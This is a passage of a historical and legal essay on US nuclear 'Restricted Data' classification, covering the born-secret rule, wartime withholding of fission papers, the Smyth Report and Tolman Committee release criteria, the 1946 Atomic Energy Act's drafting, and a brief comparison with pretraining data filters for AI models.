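# Nuclear Restricted Data and the "born secret" rule: how the United States separated open fission physics from secret weapon design, and what that implies for AI training data

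## What Restricted Data is and why the line is hard to draw

Restricted Data is a US legal category that covers information on how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, how to make the special materials they need, and how to get energy from those materials. It excludes anything the government has declassified. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it, slightly reworded, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force. The Act is usually read to mean that such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it. This rule is commonly called "born secret" or "born classified".

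Most nuclear physics, however, is public. Universities teach it and journals publish it. Since 1946, officials, scientists, judges and document reviewers have had to decide where open science ends and secret information begins, somewhere between a lecture on why uranium nuclei split and a set of weapon drawings.

### Fission and what there is to know about it

The nucleus of an atom is a cluster of protons and neutrons. In a few heavy elements, a neutron can make the nucleus split into two lighter ones, releasing energy and more neutrons. This process is called fission. In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann proved that it occurs in uranium, and laboratories in other countries soon confirmed the result and measured the energy, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. By March 1939, further work indicated that each fission releases two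 or three neutrons. If at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. A reactor holds the reaction at a steady rate, while a bomb lets it multiply until the material blows itself apart.

All of this is in school textbooks, but it isn't enough to build a bomb. One obstacle is getting the material. Uranium-235, the uranium isotope that fissions most readily, makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so separating it ("enriching" the uranium) takes heavy industry. The alternative, plutonium, hardly occurs in nature, so people make it in reactors. Someone who had the material would still need to turn it into a working device.

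Knowing the physics, knowing how to produce the material, and knowing how to design the weapon are different kinds of knowledge, but they are hard to separate. Reactor engineers and weapon designers both need to know how likely a neutron is to split a given nucleus, which is a basic physics measurement. The process that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it further for weapons. Congress's first draft of the 1946 Act tried to free basic science and restrict only technique, but according to Quist, Congress abandoned that approach because weapons, power and science seemed largely inseparable.

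### The definition, part by part

The current definition is in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*. Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of these subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
- "the production of special nuclear material";
- "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy".

The only data left out are those that the government has declassified or moved to another category under a later section of the Act.

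The weapons clause covers more than it appears to, because Congress defined its terms broadly. An atomic weapon is any device using atomic energy whose main purpose is to serve as, or help develop, a weapon, a weapon prototype or a weapon test device. The missile or aircraft that carries it doesn't count if it is a separable part. "Design" includes drawings and specifications, as well as the research and development data that bear on them, and "research and development" includes "theoretical analysis". A physics calculation on paper can therefore be weapon design data, even if the person who did it has never worked with a weapon.

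Special nuclear material is the Act's term for plutonium, enriched uranium, and anything the government later adds. The Act's definition of "produce" includes refining this material and separating it from other substances, so the production clause covers enrichment plants and the chemical plants that extract plutonium.

Taken literally, the energy clause covers the working knowledge of an entire commercial industry, because civilian power reactors run mostly on enriched uranium. The definition does not exempt this knowledge. Engineers can discuss reactors in public because the government has declassified most of that knowledge over the years.

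Congress's definition of Restricted Data does not depend on whether information is harmful, who wrote it, or whether it is already in a library. Even a harmless fact about bomb manufacture is covered. Harm matters only when the government decides what to declassify. The U.S. Code requires it to determine "from time to time" which Restricted Data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", to declassify those data, and to keep the rest under continuous review. The underlying policy has two competing aims, which are to control Restricted Data so as to protect national defense, and to permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information for the sake of "free interchange of ideas and criticism". Congress left the responsible agency to decide how to balance them.

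### From "all data" to born secret

Suppose a physicist with no government connection works out something new about how a nuclear weapon could function. The result is data concerning the design of atomic weapons, and nobody has declassified it because nobody else has seen it. If "all data" is read literally, the result is Restricted Data as soon as it exists.

Quist draws out what follows from this born-secret reading. Officials don't need to put information into the category, and they have no power to do so. They can only take information out or, since 1954, move it to a neighboring category. Information can be Restricted Data even if the government neither owns it nor paid for it. A person without a security clearance could even originate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. The Act forbids passing the idea on to anyone not authorized to receive it, but doesn't forbid having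 the idea.

The reading also extends to foreigners. The Act contains a procedure for removing information about other countries' atomic programs from the Restricted Data category, which, as Quist points out, implies that the information was in the category to begin with.

The official reason for such strict control is that nuclear weapons seemed so different from other arms, "so uniquely destructive", that slowing their spread called for extraordinary measures. This reason appears in *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a government booklet for people who check files for unmarked nuclear secrets. Quist adds that the born-secret rule in particular rests on the assumption that a new discovery might matter so much that control has to begin immediately, without waiting for somebody to notice it.

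The "born secret" rule is still an interpretation of the Act. Congress never wrote that Restricted Data is "classified"; Quist reasonably infers it from the Act's provisions for declassifying such data. No court has finally settled whether the Constitution allows the rule for information that private people produce on their own. The current regulations also describe a slightly less automatic process. Under the eCFR's *Title 10*, as it stood in August 2026, new information that fits the definition is "presumed classified" until the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification makes an initial determination.

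Other government information is unclassified until an official classifies it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) describes the classification system as governed "almost exclusively" by executive order, with the Atomic Energy Act the most notable exception. The current order is President Obama's Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009. Like its predecessor, *Executive Order 12958*, it allows an official to classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have the authority to classify and must determine that disclosure could be expected to damage national security. The information must fall into one of the order's listed subjects, and it must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control.

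If a private citizen who has never held a clearance works out an army unit's movements from newspapers, the government can't classify her notes under the order, because the notes are hers. But on the born-secret reading, her notes are Restricted Data if she works out something about the inside of a warhead from physics journals.

Ordinary classification decisions can also be counted. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions to classify something, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, and 49 million "derivative" ones, in which someone applies an existing decision to a new document. On the born-secret reading, officials make no original decisions about Restricted Data, because Congress classified all of it in 1946.

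### Penalties and injunctions

The U.S. Code sets the main penalties for communicating Restricted Data, and adjoining sections cover its acquisition and leaks by insiders. The offences differ mostly in the offender's state of mind.

| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it, lawfully or not | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, or a term of years, a fine of $100,000, or both |
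| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it, lawfully or not | "Reason to believe" that someone will use the data for either purpose | Ten years in prison, a fine of $50,000, or both |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | The same intent as in the top row | The same as in the top row |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Present and former federal employees, service members, contractors and licensees, and anyone who conspires in the disclosure | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data and that the recipient has no authorization | A fine of $12,500 |

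Until 1969, a person who acted with intent could face the death penalty. Prosecutors also needed the Attorney General's express direction to bring these charges until 1990, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

The "reason to believe" offence is the main concern for a scientist or journalist with no hostile purpose, because it requires no wish to do harm. The foreign nation that gains an advantage doesn't have to be an enemy, and the United States doesn't have to lose anything. Anyone who publishes an article knows that foreigners may read it, but the text of the Act doesn't settle whether that is reason to believe that some country *will* use the contents to its advantage. A cautious author might think it is, and a defense lawyer would certainly argue that it isn't. It seems clear, though, that born secrecy and criminal guilt are separate matters, and that a person who lacks the required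 state of mind can hold, and even pass on, Restricted Data without committing either of the offences in the top two rows.

The government can also act before anything is published. Under the U.S. Code, when the responsible agency judges that a person "is about to engage" in a violation of the Act, the Attorney General may ask a court for an order forbidding it, and the court may grant one if the agency makes its case. A government order that stops publication in advance is called a prior restraint, and American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech. Because the order must be based on a violation, the author's state of mind still matters in principle, but the court has to judge it before publication. In 1979 the government won such an order, a preliminary injunction, against the magazine *The Progressive*, and Quist knew of no other lawsuit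 over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply.

Enforcement also differs between Restricted Data and ordinary secrets. *Violations*, a short rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, cites injunctions and other court orders for breaches of the Atomic Energy Act. For information classified by executive order, it refers only to the order's own requirements and sanctions.

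### Levels, Formerly Restricted Data and the agencies in charge

Restricted Data is a category of classified information, defined by the law that makes the information secret and by its subject matter. Documents in the category also have a classification level, based on how much damage a leak could do. In the eCFR, Top Secret applies where officials could reasonably expect "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret where they could expect "serious damage", and Confidential where they could expect "undue risk to the common defense and security". A document's label shows both the level and the category. In June 2026, for example, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced a "Secret/Restricted Data" cloud computing system, set up with Amazon Web Services. "Undue risk" is also the test for declassifying Restricted Data, so information that doesn't meet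 even the Confidential standard should be declassified.

Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still classified. The 1954 Act provided for it because the armed forces had to handle facts about the weapons in their care, such as their number and location, and requiring special atomic energy clearances for everyone involved would have been burdensome. The energy and defense departments (in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense) may jointly move information out of Restricted Data if it relates mainly to the military use of weapons and ordinary military secrecy can protect it adequately. Service members can then see it with their normal clearances, but limits on sharing it with other countries remain. The U.S. Code also allows the two departments to agree to return weapon design information to Restricted Data when the reason for moving it has faded. A similar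 category, Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, holds material on other countries' nuclear programs that intelligence agencies need to use.

The statute still refers throughout to "the Commission", meaning the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which no longer exists. The AEC, a body of five civilians, took over from the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime bomb program, at the start of 1947. In January 1975 a reorganization passed by Congress split the AEC in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took the licensing of civilian reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took most of the rest, including control over Restricted Data. The Department of Energy (DOE) absorbed the latter agency in 1977 and has controlled Restricted Data ever since. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the nuclear weapons themselves, has been part of DOE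 since 2000.

### The same question in AI training data

Developers of AI language models now face a version of the classification officer's problem. A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, in a stage called pretraining, and a pretraining filter removes chosen documents from that collection beforehand. Typically a program scores each document, by looking for certain words or by using a smaller model trained to recognize the unwanted subject, and discards those above some threshold. If the aim is to keep a model from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon, the filter's designer has to decide which documents contain actionable detail, meaning information that materially shortens the work of building one, and which merely explain why such weapons work. A filter that is too broad also removes reactor engineering, medical isotopes and much of twentieth-century history,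 while one that is too narrow leaves actionable detail in. The designer has no statute to apply and nobody goes to prison over a mistake, but the designer still has to judge whether each page is science or part of a weapon, as classification officers have done since 1947.

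## Withheld fission papers, the Smyth Report and the Tolman Committee, 1939 to 1946

Physicists began to divide nuclear knowledge into what they could publish and what they should hold back in 1939, eight years before the AEC took over and with no law requiring it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions, almost alone, since 1933, pushed them to do it. He had taken out a British patent on his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists were unenthusiastic, because they thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he had in mind wouldn't work, and because secrecy in science was alien to them.

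### Szilard's proposal and Joliot's refusal

The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), pieced together what happened next from letters, cables and interviews. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

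On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, guessing correctly that Joliot's group was also investigating whether a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. Szilard warned of bombs and said he would cable if the New York physicists agreed to withhold any results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. The French found that fission does release neutrons, and *Nature* printed their result in March.

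By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. German troops had just marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and after a long argument with Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, Fermi went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Then he heard about the French article and concluded that the subject was already public and there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the useful measurement, the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depends.

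On March 31 Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, agreed to the plan, though he doubted that anyone could keep the important results from military experts. A group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers, and John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, also joined.

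Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, but he also had practical reasons. As far as he could tell, the plan came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia, and he could hardly believe that everyone would follow it. Anyone who broke it would get the credit, and probably the research money. He expected nuclear power stations long before nuclear bombs. He also doubted that papers passed privately around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced his team's discovery, so the Americans seemed to be leaking anyway.

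*Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons on April 22. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and some of them soon wrote to their governments. Weart holds that the article led to official research programs in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. By his account, only the Paris and Columbia groups had been doing this kind of experiment, so the two laboratories could have kept the number secret, at least for a while.

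### Breit's review committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. A government committee on uranium, set up that autumn, showed no interest in controlling publications. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already asked *Physical Review* to hold his own paper, in which he calculated that a reactor would probably work. He now persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He had also proposed a fund to compensate young physicists, since those without a reputation lose the most by not publishing.

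Two papers from that spring show how hard it was to leave the decision to authors. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, had worked out that a reactor should turn some of its uranium into a new element, plutonium, that would itself fission. He had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. He thought his idea was probably too speculative to do harm, but he asked Szilard, who persuaded him to withhold it. Then the June 15 issue of *Physical Review* carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They hadn't noticed that their work had anything to do with fission, so they had no reason to ask anyone. The letter's publication annoyed British scientists so much that they had their embassy protest.

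By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had organized the censorship. He got the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to appoint a committee on publications, and he took charge of its uranium subcommittee. He wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him fission papers before printing them. The subcommittee circulated each paper by mail, cleared the innocuous ones for publication, and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled everything American physicists published about fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

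Fermi joked years later that secrecy "was not started by generals, was not started by security officers" but by physicists, and by Szilard above all. Quist quotes the remark in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* and describes some of the harm secrecy did. Breit remained so secretive about research on fast neutrons that he probably slowed the American bomb project. Szilard came to regret the practice of telling each scientist only what their own task required. In 1945 he told a Senate committee that this practice had kept the Americans from realizing in 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that they had to learn this from the British in 1941.

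### The graphite measurement

The most famous paper withheld in 1940 reported that carbon, an ordinary element, very rarely absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The realistic candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that factories already made for electrodes. The choice depended largely on how often a carbon nucleus absorbs a neutron. Anderson and Fermi measured this at Columbia in the spring of 1940, using several tons of graphite. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior physicist who looked after the group's affairs at Columbia, asked him as well.

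In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg. They got a much higher figure and decided that graphite was unsuitable. The German project then relied on heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist agrees that the German effort could have looked quite different. If they are right, withholding that one measurement had more effect than most official secrecy. It also misled friendly scientists, since the British, and the French who had fled to England, regarded carbon as an unlikely choice too.

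Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute much of this story. They translated the German reports and used modern software to simulate Bothe's experiment. The simulation showed that any air gaps between Bothe's graphite blocks made no noticeable difference, although Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, blamed such gaps after the war. Bothe's graphite did absorb too many neutrons, because it contained traces of boron, a strong neutron absorber. He understandably missed the boron, because he burned some of the graphite and tested the ash, and part of the boron escaped during the burning. Fermi had done the same test less than two weeks earlier, and the missing boron puzzled the Columbia group too.

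German physicists did find the boron, and Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported it a few months after Bothe's experiment. When the German Army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged that the sample had been impure. It rejected graphite anyway, because it considered purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce. Germany was short of coke, the raw material of graphite, and needed what it had for steel. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They succeeded once they found a Pennsylvania oil company with unusually pure coke and the government gave their orders the highest wartime priority.

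According to Park and colleagues, the secret American figure, Fermi's result of 1940, was close to the modern value "almost certainly by mistake". Both countries also relied on an inaccurate figure for a related property of carbon, taken from a published measurement made at Columbia in 1935.

If Park and colleagues are right, the withheld paper mattered less than the older accounts suggest. The Germans could have learned from it that carbon itself was suitable, but it couldn't have given them clean coke. Publication might still have mattered somewhat, because Bothe's figure would have conflicted with an American one printed in 1940. German physicists would then have had good reason to look for an impurity as soon as Bothe had his result, a year before the Army's decision.

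### What Flerov read into the journals

Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, was a lieutenant in the Soviet forces in 1942. According to Scientific Russia's short note on his life, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and that their governments had classified the work, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start building a bomb.

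Flerov's inference was correct, and Breit's committee had helped make it possible. Removing nearly every paper on a subject hides the details, but a specialist who follows the journals can notice that the papers are missing.

The letter's importance is easy to overstate, however, because Soviet spies were supplying far more than a hint. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb project, says that a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet police and intelligence services, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after receiving separate intelligence about German work.

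Soviet physicists had also learned from an open publication. In 1940 a mathematical journal in Cambridge printed a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, on how to calculate the amount of material that a chain reaction needs. Peierls had wondered whether he should publish it. He and Otto Frisch, another refugee, then used the method in a secret memorandum showing that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, read the published paper, did their own calculation, and also concluded that a fairly small amount would be enough. Because the paper was mathematical, a reviewer looking for experiments on uranium could easily have let it through.

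### The Smyth Report's test

By the summer of 1945 the Manhattan Project had kept its work secret for three years, and its leaders had to decide what to say once a bomb exploded. They had commissioned Henry Smyth, a project physicist, to write a general account of the work. President Truman approved its release, and the government published it on August 11, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The account soon became known as the Smyth Report.

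The Smyth Report was meant partly to protect secrets. Quist explains in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that the project's leaders expected heavy pressure from the press and politicians and knew that many participants would be eager to talk. An official account would show everyone what they could discuss, which would make the rest easier to guard. It would also credit the people who had done the work and help citizens make informed decisions about atomic energy.

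Smyth needed a rule for what to include. He and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, drew one up in the spring of 1945. It had three parts, each with two alternatives:

- **Part I.** The information is important for a reasonable understanding of what the project as a whole had done, *or* it is of real scientific interest and likely to help scientists in the United States.
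- **Part II.** Competent scientists already generally know it, *or* they could deduce or guess it from what they know, given that the project succeeded.
- **Part III.** It has "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs", *or* a small group of competent scientists could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory in a year or less. The group would have 15 members, at most five of them senior.

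A separate rule excluded anything about the actual construction of a bomb.

Quist says that information had to satisfy at least one alternative in each part. But the wording he quotes joins Parts I and II with "and" and Parts II and III with "or", so read literally, it would require a fact to satisfy only Part I and either Part II or Part III.

The statement that uranium nuclei release neutrons when they split passes all three parts, so Smyth could include it on either reading. It passes Part I because nobody could understand the project without it, and Part II because it had been in print since 1939. It has a bearing on bombs, but it passes Part III by the second alternative because small university groups had discovered it within months.

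Part I requires a positive reason to publish, so harmless information does not qualify on that basis alone. For example, a sentence about how many meals the cooks served at one of the construction camps would be useless to a bomb builder, but it would fail Part I because it explains nothing about the project as a whole and no scientist needs it.

The two readings give different results if, say, a project doctor finds that a certain solvent irritates the skin. If the finding is new, useful to other doctors, and not something outsiders could have guessed, it passes Part I, fails Part II, and passes Part III because it has nothing to do with making bombs. Smyth would have to leave it out under Quist's reading but could print it under the literal wording. The literal wording gives the more sensible answer here, though it is riskier elsewhere because it would also release a fact that outsiders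 could guess but couldn't confirm without a large industrial effort.

The college laboratory benchmark in Part III, the most original part of the test, measures a secret by the work someone else would need to rediscover it. If 15 people could find a fact in a year, hiding it adds at most 15 years of one person's labor to a rival's work, which a government would hardly notice. By this standard, the graphite measurement of 1940 was probably releasable in 1945, because a few physicists at Columbia had made it within months. The benchmark's weakness is that it applies to one fact at a time, while a report contains hundreds. A rival who would need a year to find each fact might save a lot of work by getting them all at once, already checked and organized.

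### What the Smyth Report gave away

Several prominent people thought the Smyth Report had given away too much. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the AEC, called its release a serious, though authorized, breach of security. President Eisenhower later said that it contained "too many details, to no useful purpose". Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the use of the bomb had disclosed half the scientific secrets and that the report had disclosed half of the rest. He thought only engineering know-how was left.

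James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British scientists on the project, had been uneasy about the report but came to accept it. He estimated that it would save a foreign government no more than three months, and he thought that releasing it might well be necessary to keep the "really essential facts" secure. Groves pointed out that no one could control the biggest secret, which was that the bomb had worked. The Americans themselves hadn't known it would until they had spent almost two billion dollars. Harold Urey, who had directed much of the project's work on uranium enrichment, explained that the Americans had followed many lines of research and discarded many of them, while another country, knowing that a bomb could work, could now go ahead with confidence.

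But Urey's argument also counts against the report. Hiroshima showed that at least one method worked. A general history of the project tells a reader much more about which methods the Americans tried and which they kept. That knowledge can save years, even if each fact is easy to rediscover. Quist considers the report probably the most significant declassification of atomic energy information ever made, judged by its value to countries seeking weapons. Chadwick's estimate of three months may still have been about right for a country like the Soviet Union, with strong physicists and a project already under way, but countries that started in later decades probably gained more.

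In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on how the bomb worked, partly to protest secrecy. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012) describes how they started from the Smyth Report and extrapolated "into dangerous territory" wherever their knowledge allowed. By early 1946 they had compiled their notes into a book-length manuscript, which displeased the War Department. They were a smaller group than the one in Smyth's test and took less than a year, but they worked only on paper and would not have produced any bomb material.

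Editors also used the Smyth Report to judge what they could publish. In March 1946 Tate, still the editor of *Physical Review*, wanted to print 18 papers and letters that their authors had held back during the war, including two from early 1941 that reported the discovery of plutonium. He judged that the letters contained nothing the report hadn't already indicated. Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, agreed that further delay would only harm research, but he worried about the "spy scare hysteria" of the time and suggested asking Tolman. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces Tate's correspondence.

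Tolman replied that such a paper belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor had any legal duty to consult anyone. He still advised asking the Army, partly because of the Espionage Act. He guessed that most of the material was about to be declassified, though a few items might need to be removed. It isn't clear whether Tate took the advice. Many of the papers appeared in the April issue, fulfilling Breit's 1940 promise to authors. Tolman's view of the law was soon out of date, because the Atomic Energy Act applied regardless of ownership.

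### The Tolman Committee

The Smyth Report's test covered a single book, but the Manhattan Project had produced thousands of documents, and scientists returning to their universities wanted to know what they could teach and publish. According to Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, Groves had expected Congress to settle the matter quickly, and when he realized it wouldn't, he asked the project's leading scientists for rules. Tolman assembled a committee of seven, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb, and the Nobel laureates Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Urey. They first met on November 13, 1945, and sent Groves a report four days later.

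The committee listed eight reasons for releasing information. Six were to advance science in general, nonmilitary nuclear science, military nuclear science, and the three corresponding kinds of technology. The other two were that people outside the project already substantially knew the information, and that they could easily get it by theory or minor experiments. The committee also listed three reasons for withholding information: disclosure might endanger military security, weaken the American position in international talks, or damage the government's patents. Military progress was a reason for release, since weapons research also suffers when its scientists can't read each other's work.

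The members considered and rejected another reason for release, that some information can't be kept secret. They didn't assign weights to their criteria. They expected the weights to change with experience, the general state of knowledge and technology, and the international situation.

The committee then went through the project's work topic by topic and put each topic into one of three classes.

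| Class | What it contained | When to release it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Basic science with little direct application to producing material or using weapons | Immediately |
| II | Basic science valuable to researchers but with a direct bearing on production or weapons; technology important for peacetime uses but also for production or weapons | At a date that depends on how likely and how close war seems |
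| III | Information with an immediate military application and mostly little value to science or industry; also production capacities and the number of bombs | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war |

Class II is the difficult category because it holds information that is both good science and useful to a bomb builder. The committee made the release date depend on world politics instead of trying to separate the two uses. A physicist can't judge world politics from a paper's contents. Part of Class III had little to do with physics. The committee put the number of bombs there so that the President and Congress could decide what to reveal about military policy.

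The Tolman Committee's members disliked secrecy even as they organized it. They told Groves that hiding scientific information could not contribute to national security in the long term. If war seemed likely within five or ten years, they thought, there were probably good reasons for close control. But that control would "disastrously" weaken the country perhaps twenty years on, when its strength would depend on "completely free and open development of science". They were confident in this longer view but offered no evidence for it. They also left the government to decide how likely war was, so anyone who took the threat seriously could accept their whole philosophy and still release very little.

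### Rigid rules or expert judgment

After Truman approved the policy, the Army turned the committee's list into the first declassification guide, dated March 30, 1946. The committee had warned against giving reviewers the whole list, because it gave an overall picture of the project. The Army therefore issued six versions, each for a different kind of work, and gave reviewers only those they needed.

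The Army declassified documents one at a time. The director of the organization responsible for the work checked each document for secrets and for harm to the government's patents. A "Responsible Reviewer", a scientist with expertise in the subject, then examined it independently. If the two agreed, the document went to the Army's declassification officer for a final decision. If they disagreed, a senior reviewer decided.

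A dispute soon arose over topics the guide didn't mention. The Army didn't let anyone publish information unless the guide specifically listed it as unclassified. Several scientists objected that the guide was supposed to give broad guidance and leave the details to reviewers. In July 1946 John Manley, a reviewer who handled weapons, told the Army that the guide could be either "a body of law" that covered every possible point, which people could apply without any scientific background, or a real guide that gave competent people a basis for using their judgment consistently.

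A colonel replied within two weeks that reviewing would always require "a high degree of professional competence", and the Army accepted that the reviewer's judgment was essential to the process. Relying on judgment was probably the only workable answer, because no list written in March could name everything in the project's files. However, two competent reviewers can disagree about the same page. Wellerstein similarly writes that nuclear secrets in general range from basic concept to specific implementation, with "no hard-and-fast line" between them.

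Manley and three other senior reviewers met in Berkeley in August 1946 to discuss changes to the guide. They told Groves in their report that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information" and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two was bad for the national welfare. This came close to the argument that the Tolman Committee had rejected nine months earlier. The graphite episode supports the reviewers only in part, because an error can keep a fact hidden for longer than censors intended. German physicists measured carbon's absorption themselves, as anyone could, but got it wrong.

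Truman had signed the Atomic Energy Act less than two weeks before the Berkeley meeting, and its definition of Restricted Data made no exception for facts of nature. Declassification continued anyway. By the end of 1946 the Army had released about 500 documents, and the AEC then kept the Tolman Committee's policy.

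## Congress tries to separate science from technique, 1946 to 1959

The law that Truman signed in August 1946 started out as a much more open bill. In October 1945 the War Department had sent Congress the May-Johnson bill. Many Manhattan Project scientists, especially those at Chicago and Oak Ridge, campaigned against it because they thought it gave the military too much control and made security too strict. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, took up their cause and that December introduced a rival bill, which according to Wellerstein "looked like something the scientists would have written".

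### McMahon's first bill

McMahon's bill divided information about atomic energy into two categories. "Basic scientific information" would circulate freely. "Related technical information" would circulate as liberally as possible, but the new Atomic Energy Commission could restrict it for national security, within the terms of the Espionage Act, the 1917 law against spying.

The drafters let anyone publish theoretical knowledge of physics, chemistry, biology and therapy. The rest of the clause, which Quist quotes, added "all results capable of accomplishment" but excluded the processes and techniques for accomplishing them, which the AEC could restrict. For example, a scientist could have written that reactors turn uranium into plutonium and that chemists can then extract it, while the AEC kept the workings of the extraction plant secret.

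Measurements are harder to classify. The carbon figure that Szilard persuaded Fermi to keep secret in 1940 is a result in the ordinary sense, so McMahon's bill would apparently have allowed its release. The bill would also have allowed people to disclose that a particular production method worked.

W. H. Davis, a witness at the Senate hearings in January 1946, said that in his experience basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Senator Edwin Johnson, who had co-sponsored the War Department's bill, said he couldn't recall a single scientist among the witnesses who thought the military uses of atomic energy could be separated from the peaceful ones. If he was right, even a perfect line between science and technique wouldn't have separated the two uses, because much of the technique for making power also applied to making bombs.

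### The rewrite of April 1946

Members of McMahon's committee worried more about "the secret" than the scientists did, according to a study by Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, that forms the appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Hewlett writes that in January and February 1946 the committee learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in Canada and the United States. Wellerstein says that Groves leaked the Canadian story to the press. Groves wasn't especially alarmed by the spying in Canada, since he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important, but the news badly hurt the campaign against secrecy.

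In April the committee rewrote the bill. It changed "Dissemination" to "Control" in the title of the section on information, and made every aim of the law subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". It also abandoned the distinction between scientific and technical information and instead created Restricted Data, with nearly the same definition as today.

Many in the House thought even this was too lax. Some conservatives called the bill a plot to hand the bomb to the Soviet Union, and a motion to send it back to committee failed by only nine votes. The House added the death penalty for the worst offenses, and it stayed in the final law. The scientists put up little resistance. Wellerstein thinks their movement had lost energy and that by then they wanted any law that kept the military from running everything.

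Rejecting the May-Johnson bill may have led to a worse system of secrecy. According to Wellerstein, the bill would have let the new commission write rules about what was secret, much as the Army and Navy did, and stamp its own documents accordingly. He considers the special system that Congress adopted instead much worse.

The final Act kept the earlier draft's promise to encourage the spread of scientific information, but it classified nearly all the science in question. McMahon defended this contradiction by arguing that looking for a policy between the two extremes would produce rational discussion. Wellerstein is openly skeptical of that argument.

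### Whether anyone intended the born-secret reading

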